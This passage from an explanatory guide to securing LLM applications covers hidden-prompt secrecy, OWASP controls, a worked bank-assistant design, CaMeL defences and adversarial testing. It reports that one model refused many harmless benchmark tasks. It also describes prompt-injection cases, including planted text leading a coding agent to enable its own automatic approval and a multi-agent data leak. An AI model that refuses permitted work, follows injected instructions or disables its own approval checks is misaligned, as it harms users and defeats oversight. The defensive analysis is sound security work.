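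ProxyPrompt searches for a substitute prompt that both preserves the product's behaviour and makes the model produce an unrelated sentence when someone asks for its instructions. Adding the second goal raised the share of protected prompts from 81% to 95%. In the remaining cases, the attacker learned only the general purpose of a prompt for sorting text into categories. The models kept at least 93% of their performance on every task, and the developer could add instructions in plain text without repeating the search.

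ProxyPrompt beat every defence Zhuang and colleagues compared it with, but the prompts in the main tests had at most 834 tokens, while those of the big chatbots run to thousands of words. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model can use it only if the provider offers it as a service, as Zhuang and colleagues propose. It can't hide tool names from anyone who can watch the tool calls, because the calls must contain the real names.

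### Decoys

The simplest decoy is a false prompt that the model might reveal instead of the real one. In *ProxyPrompt*, putting a decoy before the real prompt protected only 6% of prompts, barely more than with no defence. The model has to read both prompts, so it can repeat both.

Decoys are more promising for detecting copying. A developer could add to the prompt a harmless sentence or the name of an invented tool that appears nowhere else, then watch for it in public collections of prompts and in competitors' products. By giving each business customer a different decoy, the developer could also tell whose copy had leaked. The Dragos team's planted passwords worked on the same principle.

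An invented tool could also help the developer detect a leak. No normal task would need the tool, so a call to it would suggest that someone had written an injection from a copied schema. But the model might also call it by mistake, and its description would take up space in every conversation. A careful attacker could remove such decoys by comparing two copies of the prompt or paraphrasing the text. Even when a decoy works, the developer learns of the leak only after it has happened.

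### Changing the prompt every session

Software could give each session its own version of the hidden prompt, with different wording, delimiters around outside text and random tool names. If the weather app's `send_alert` became `tool_7391` for one session, the software would translate the name back before running the call. This variation should help most against prompt injection, because an attacker who plants text for someone else's session could not extract that session's version, while a jailbreaker could still extract the one in their own.

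The evidence suggests that rewording the prompt or changing its delimiters would not help much. In the *QueryIPI* experiment, related public prompts served attackers about as well on average as the exact text, and an attacker who knew the original wording of a reworded prompt would have a similar approximate copy. Changing the delimiters looks equally weak, since slightly altered headings in the StruQ study fooled models that weren't trained to resist injection almost as often as exact copies did. Larger, random changes might work better, but a model can also mistake who is speaking because of a passage's style, which new delimiters don't change.

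Random tool names would at least defeat planted text that relies on the model to copy a finished tool call exactly. But the model still has to know what each tool does, so an attacker can describe the action and leave the model to find the current name. That attacker is roughly in the position of someone who has never seen the schema. In *QueryIPI*, such attackers did well on some simulated agents and badly on others, so the benefit of random names would probably vary just as widely. An experiment that changed only the tool names would give a better estimate.

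Variation also makes a product harder to run. Staff have to test many versions and track which one produced each log. Many providers charge less when a prompt begins with a long passage they have recently processed, and changing the prompt near the start loses that discount. The message markers can't change from session to session, because the developer trained the model on one fixed set.

### What secrecy is good for

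Keeping the prompt secret helps a little. An attacker without it needs more attempts, which gives monitoring a chance to detect the attack, and some casual users will give up. This advantage shrinks quickly once a popular product's prompt reaches a public archive, but it may last longer for a small company's internal tool.

Keeping the prompt secret can also protect commercial work. Jiang and colleagues point out that competitors can often use the same model, so the prompt may be a bigger competitive advantage than the model itself. A rival can still copy the product's behaviour, but that takes more work than copying the prompt and may miss rules that rarely apply.

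OpenAI says that publishing a detailed policy on which dangerous information a model must withhold could directly cause harm, because the policy may have to describe that information. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page for staff and students at the University of California, San Francisco, attributes the secrecy of OpenAI's system instructions partly to concerns about security and misuse. This is the university's explanation, and the page does not say how secrecy would prevent misuse.

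The *Model Spec* lets developers disclose part of a prompt. In one example, a shop's prompt tells the assistant that it can't give refunds and should use sympathetic language when explaining this. The developer allows the assistant to share the first rule but not the second. OpenAI encourages developers to mark private passages, and the model should treat unmarked text as confidential.

Honesty limits this confidentiality. The model must not silently follow hidden instructions that significantly change how it should respond if doing so would mislead the user. Instead, it should acknowledge the conflict in broad terms, without mentioning the instructions. Instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential are exempt, which weakens the protection because a dishonest developer could use that label to avoid it.

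### What publication adds

Publishing the prompt lets people check what a company has told its model to do. Without it, a user may not know whether an answer reflects the model's training or an instruction from the company that runs the product. Better methods of hiding prompts make such checks harder, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that someone could use ProxyPrompt to conceal harmful behaviour from oversight.

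OpenAI publishes its rules in general form in the *Model Spec*. There it promises ChatGPT users further transparency when it significantly changes the model's behaviour, for instance through system messages, and encourages other developers to share their policies too. The document may leave out details, and according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its opening statement of goals is not meant as an instruction to the model. Readers can compare how OpenAI wants its models to behave with what they do, but the document doesn't show them the hidden prompt ChatGPT received in a particular conversation.

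Anthropic's dated prompts allow a closer check, which is how Willison noticed that the rules for ending abusive conversations were missing. But xAI's published prompt lacked the line that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. A published prompt is useful for scrutiny only if it is current and states what it omits.

Publishing the prompt also helps attackers, who can read the exact wording of every rule without sending any queries. This adds little when copies have already leaked, as with well-known chatbots, but it could help attackers a lot with an obscure product, whose prompt few outsiders would check for mistakes.

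### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have already settled a similar question. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Only the key has to stay secret. A key is short, and its users can replace it as soon as they suspect a leak.

A system prompt works poorly as a secret key because most users of a product share the same one, the model reads it in every conversation, and the product's behaviour reveals much of what it contains. Replacing it after a leak helps little if the new version has to produce the same behaviour. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the prompt should therefore be treated as part of the design rather than the key, and the product should remain secure even when attackers have read it.

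The principle still allows a company to keep its prompt private for commercial reasons and to use PromptKeeper or a substitute prompt to make copying harder, as long as nothing dangerous happens if the protection fails. The company can test this before launch by giving its testers the complete hidden prompt, including the tool schemas, and seeing what they can do with it.

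## How to keep permissions and secrets outside the model

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a product must stay secure even after attackers have read its prompt, so its secrets and permission checks have to be kept outside the prompt. OWASP recommends four measures. The table gives a mechanism for each, using a bank assistant based on two of OWASP's examples. The assistant's system prompt contains the $5,000 daily transfer limit and the key to the bank's payment service.

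| OWASP's advice | Mechanism | In the bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data out of the prompt | The server that runs the tools holds the credentials | The payment key moves from the prompt to that server |
| Don't rely on the prompt for strict control of behaviour | Ordinary code enforces the limits | The server adds up the day's transfers and rejects any that would take the total above $5,000 |
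| Put guardrails outside the model | A separate program checks the output | A filter blocks replies that contain another customer's account number |
| Enforce security controls independently of the model | The server checks permissions, and each agent has only the access it needs | An agent that reads statements can't make transfers |

OWASP (2026) updated its list of top risks in August. The ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* include "hidden context exposure" but no longer include system prompt leakage. The new name is broader and would also fit leaked tool schemas.

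### Redesigning the bank assistant

The original system prompt might look like this:

```text
You are the bank's assistant. Help customers check balances and send money.
A customer may send at most $5,000 per day.
Payment service key: EXAMPLE-KEY-001
```

Anyone who extracts this prompt can try the key on the payment service or try to get the model to make an exception to the limit.

The developer should first cancel the key, since copies of the old prompt may survive in logs or public collections. The developer then stores a new key on the tool server, the program that carries out tool calls. The server adds the key to its request to the payment service, so the key never enters the model's context. The server must also leave the key out of results and error messages, because the model reads those.

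Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, handles some secrets in a similar way. GitHub (2026) announced that users can keep client secrets for MCP servers in the editor's secret storage. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* describes an experimental feature for commands that ask for a password. The user types the password into a masked field, and it goes to the requesting program without reaching the model or the chat history.

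To send money, the bank's model now writes a call like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_money",
  "arguments": {
    "from_account": "A-17",
    "payee": "P-04",
    "amount": 1000
  }
}
```

The tool has no parameter for the customer's identity. If it had one, the model would have to fill it in, and an attacker could try to make it name somebody else. The server instead takes the identity from the session, which the bank's login system created when the customer signed in. In simplified form, its code does the following:

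```python
def send_money(session, from_account, payee, amount):
    customer = session.customer_id
    with lock(customer):
        if owner_of(from_account) != customer:
            return "Rejected: not this customer's account"
        if payee not in registered_payees(customer):
            return "Rejected: unknown payee"
        if amount <= 0:
            return "Rejected: invalid amount"
        if sent_today(customer) + amount > 5000:
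            return "Rejected: over the daily limit"
        return transfer(from_account, payee, amount)
```

Suppose the customer has already sent $4,200 today and wants to send another $1,000. A jailbreak convinces the model that the limit doesn't apply, and the model writes the call above. The call is well formed, so it passes the parser's validation. The account belongs to the customer and the payee is on the customer's list. The server then adds up the day's transfers:

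$$4{,}200 + 1{,}000 = 5{,}200 > 5{,}000$$

It rejects the call, and the customer can still send $800. Splitting the money into ten $100 transfers doesn't get around the limit, because the first eight use it up and the ninth fails.

The lock makes the server finish one transfer before it checks the next, because an agent can make several calls at once. Without the lock, the server could check two $600 transfers against the same total of $4,200. It would approve both, since each would appear to bring the total to $4,800, and the customer would have sent $5,400. The server also checks that the amount is positive, because a transfer of minus $1,000 might lower the running total and let the customer send more.

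Reading this code doesn't let an attacker change the session or the total. OWASP wants such controls to be deterministic and auditable. The server's code is deterministic because it always gives the same answer to the same call in the same circumstances, and the bank can make it auditable by logging each decision.

The server should apply the same identity check when the model requests a balance, so that the model never receives another customer's data. The output filter is a backup that looks up every account number in a reply and blocks the reply if one belongs to someone else. Like other text filters, it can miss a disguised number, so the bank shouldn't depend on it alone.

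OWASP also advises developers to use several agents when tasks need different levels of access. The bank could have a statement agent that answers questions about past transactions and a payment agent that makes transfers. The statement agent reads text outsiders have written, such as the reference on an incoming payment, but has read-only credentials. An injection could make it give a false answer but not move money, as long as the statement agent can't pass the injected text to the payment agent.

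### Allowlists and confirmation

Checking the user's permissions does not stop an injected instruction to do something the user is allowed to do. Suppose the bank has only one agent, and an outsider sends the customer one dollar with a payment reference that tells the assistant to transfer $500 to the outsider's account. If the model follows the instruction, the call arrives in the customer's own session and passes the account check. It also passes the limit check, since it would bring the day's total to $4,700. Only the payee check stops the transfer, because the outsider isn't on the customer's list.

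That list is an allowlist, which names the permitted values and rules out everything else. Allowlists are also useful for text that goes into the hidden prompt. GitHub's *System prompt injection*, which documents a code-scanning rule, advises developers to keep users' text out of system prompts and tool descriptions or, if they can't, to accept only values from a fixed list. In GitHub's corrected example, the schema lists the permitted values and the tool's code checks them again, so a call that doesn't follow the schema still fails.

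An allowlist protects only if the comparison is exact. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a flaw, since fixed, in how the editor recognised trusted websites. The editor matched the text of an address against a pattern without properly working out which site the address belonged to, so an attacker's site could pass as trusted. An allowlist also doesn't limit what an agent does on approved sites and services. Microsoft warns that access to an approved service may let an agent change things as well as read them.

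The agent must not be able to extend the allowlist either. If the bank assistant had a tool for adding payees, an attacker could inject instructions to add a new payee and then request the transfer. The bank should have customers add payees on a separate screen that the assistant can't operate.

For a large transfer or the first payment to a new payee, the bank can also ask the customer to confirm. The bank's code should build the confirmation screen from the arguments in the call, because a misled model might describe the transfer wrongly. Microsoft similarly tells users of coding agents to check the tool inputs as well as the agent's explanation. The customer's approval should apply only to that payee and amount, and come through a button that the model can't press.

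People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them or turn them off. In *August 2025 (version 1.104)*, the notes for a VS Code release that came out in September, Microsoft reported that users had been switching on automatic approval for all tools without thinking enough about the consequences. Some wrongly believed they needed this setting to approve terminal commands automatically. Microsoft added a prominent warning and renamed the setting, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. The company gave no figures, and its observation doesn't show how carefully people read the requests they do receive.

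Asking for approval less often should help. GitHub explains that VS Code runs some standard tools, such as the file-reading tool, without asking, because approving every call would be tedious. The bank could likewise let a customer pay the usual rent without an extra step. VS Code can also use a model to review an agent's actions and decide which need approval, but Microsoft warns that this review can be wrong.

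### An agent that could approve its own actions

Confirmation offers no protection if the agent can turn it off. In August 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and the Visual Studio programming environment. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker with no privileges on a victim's computer could use the flaw to run code there, though the victim had to take some action. Microsoft rated the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and fixed the flaw in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022.

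The record classifies the flaw only as command injection, but it links to a report on security researcher Johann Rehberger's website. GitHub, describing Rehberger's finding in general terms, says that planted text could lead an agent to edit a settings file and turn on automatic approval for itself. VS Code did ask users whether to keep each edit, but the agent had already saved the file by then, so the new setting could take effect before the user answered.

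In September 2025, VS Code began making agents ask before editing certain files, including configuration files and anything outside the user's project. This would interrupt the attack, but Microsoft warns that commands and other tools may still change sensitive files without this confirmation, and that automatic approval can bypass it. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in another coding agent.

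Approval rules are safer stored where the agent has no permission to write. Companies can deliver Copilot's settings through the software that manages their employees' computers, and programs running under an employee's account normally can't change settings delivered this way. In the bank, the transfer limit, the payee list and the confirmation rules belong in a database that the assistant's credentials can't change.

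A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, and in VS Code those restrictions still apply after the user approves the command. However, Copilot's sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, so a user who wants to prevent data from leaving the computer has to change that setting.

### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the data

Allowlists and confirmation limit the damage once a model has followed an injected instruction. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is designed to keep outsiders' text from determining the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between one model that plans the task without seeing any untrusted data and another that reads the data but has no tools.

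Suppose the bank assistant can read a customer's email, and the customer asks it to pay the latest bill from Nordic Plumbing, a registered payee. With CaMeL, the process has four steps:

1. The planning model reads the customer's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the planning model never sees.
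3. The other model, which CaMeL calls quarantined, reads the email and returns the amount due.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the developer's policies allow those values in that call.

The program might look like this:

```python
bill = find_email(sender="Nordic Plumbing")
amount = ask_quarantined_model(bill, "What is the total due?")
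send_money(from_account="A-17", payee="P-04", amount=amount)
```

An instruction in the bill to pay someone else can't add another transfer, even if the attacker knows the exact name and parameters of every tool, because the planning model finished the program before anything opened the email. But the text could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong amount. A policy could require the customer to confirm any amount that came from an email, and the server's limit would still apply. If a program has several branches, text from outsiders can also influence which one runs.

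These guarantees can fail when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and also emailed the data to an outside address.

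The researchers propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so values derived from tool output must go through the data channel, which the receiving agent's planning model can't access. The bank's statement and payment agents would need the same separation.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using two sets of tasks for teams of agents. AssetOpsBench contains professional tasks about managing industrial equipment. MultiAgentDojo is a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table shows the share of tasks the teams completed when nobody attacked them.

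| Backend model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

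The MultiAgentDojo figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 of the 97 tasks, which the model refused although they were harmless. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. All the figures in the table are uncertain by 5 to 11 percentage points, so GPT-5.5's small loss with CaMeL on AssetOpsBench could be due to chance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the performance loss tends to shrink as models become more capable. This fits the multi-CaMeL results better than those for ordinary CaMeL, which lowered Fable 5's AssetOpsBench score by 21 points and the older GPT-4.1's by 17.

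Most failures happened because the program had to be complete before the agent had seen any data. If the customer asks the assistant to deal with a letter from the tax office, the right action depends on what the letter says. An ordinary agent can read the letter before deciding what to do, but a CaMeL agent can only do what its program already provides for. However, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that injections succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named the action. Some of the tasks CaMeL failed are therefore probably ones that an unprotected agent could complete only at considerable risk.

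CaMeL cut the average attack success rate on MultiAgentDojo from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. The benefit depended on the model. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the injections, while GPT-5.5 followed none of 949. CaMeL therefore lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 13 percentage points without preventing any attacks in this test. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model might still succeed.

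Garby and colleagues found that the current interpreter can label a value as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so a bank would still need the checks on its server.

### What security rules in the prompt still add

Microsoft tells VS Code users that instructions guide the model but "aren't an enforcement boundary". Instructions can still prevent some harm. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used known attacks to write security rules for coding agents and put up to 10,000 characters of them in the system prompt. They tested the rules on six models with harmful requests from RedCode, a benchmark for coding agents.

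| Rules in the system prompt | Harmful commands: attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| One set for all kinds of attack | 43.6% |
| Rules for a group of related attacks | 36.2% |
| Rules for the exact kind of attack | 14.5% |

The general rules worked about as well as Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests (42.7%). They also reduced the average severity of malware the agents wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 on a scale of 10. The most specific rules worked far better against harmful commands, but developers can use them only if they know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

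With the general rules, the models refused an average of only 0.14% of 731 harmless programming tasks on safety grounds. However, Wu and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks the agents could still complete. The rules may have made the agent using GPT-oss-120B worse at its work in general. With another version of the general rules, based on recorded failures, it refused only 0.1% of harmful requests but failed to carry out most of the rest.

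Protection against harmful commands weakened when attackers framed their requests as part of an invented role or scenario. Against these jailbreaks, the version based on recorded failures let 47.8% of attacks succeed, compared with 43.2% for Llama Guard 3. The study did not cover attackers who had read the complete system prompt, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the exact rules could help someone find gaps in them.

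In the redesigned bank, the system prompt can still mention the $5,000 limit, so the assistant can tell a customer that only $800 is left for the day without attempting a transfer that the server will reject. Written rules also cover behaviour that is hard to check in code, such as giving misleading advice about a loan.

### Testing with the prompt disclosed

A company can find out how much its security depends on secrecy by comparing attackers who have the hidden prompt with attackers who don't. For the bank assistant, the test could work as follows:

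1. The bank randomly divides its testers into two groups with equal time and the same number of attempts. The informed group gets the complete system prompt, the tool schemas, the chat template and the name of the backend model. The other group gets only an ordinary customer account.
2. The bank sets up test accounts and gives the tool server a fake key. It defines success as something software can verify, such as a transfer above the limit, a payment to an unregistered payee or the appearance of the fake key outside the server.
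3. Both groups see the results of their attempts and can change their approach.
4. The bank also runs ordinary tasks without attacks, including some that leave the choice of action to the assistant, and records how many it completes.
5. For each kind of harm, the bank calculates the difference between the two groups' attack success rates:

$$D = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{informed}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{uninformed}}$$

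A large difference means a leak would make that attack much easier, so the bank should move the relevant protection out of the prompt. If both groups often succeed, the difference may be small, but the product is insecure even while its prompt stays secret.

The number of attempts affects how certain the results are. If informed testers succeed in 20% of 200 attempts and uninformed testers in 10% of 200, the difference is 10 percentage points, give or take about 7. If nobody succeeds in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Both calculations assume independent attempts, which isn't quite right when testers learn from earlier failures, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

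Testers need to be able to adapt their attacks because fixed attacks are a weak test of a defence. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, some of them on an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. One filter stopped every fixed attack on this agent, but attacks adapted to the filter succeeded 28% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on the agent close to zero, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against adapted ones. The attacker in that study didn't know which defence was in use and could see only whether an attempt had worked, so the bank's informed testers would know considerably more.

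The bank should also let testers bypass the model and send calls straight to the tool server from an ordinary customer's session, as if they had taken complete control of the assistant. Any unauthorized transfer that succeeds this way is a fault in the server's code. This part of the test doesn't use the model, so the bank can run it automatically whenever a developer changes the server.
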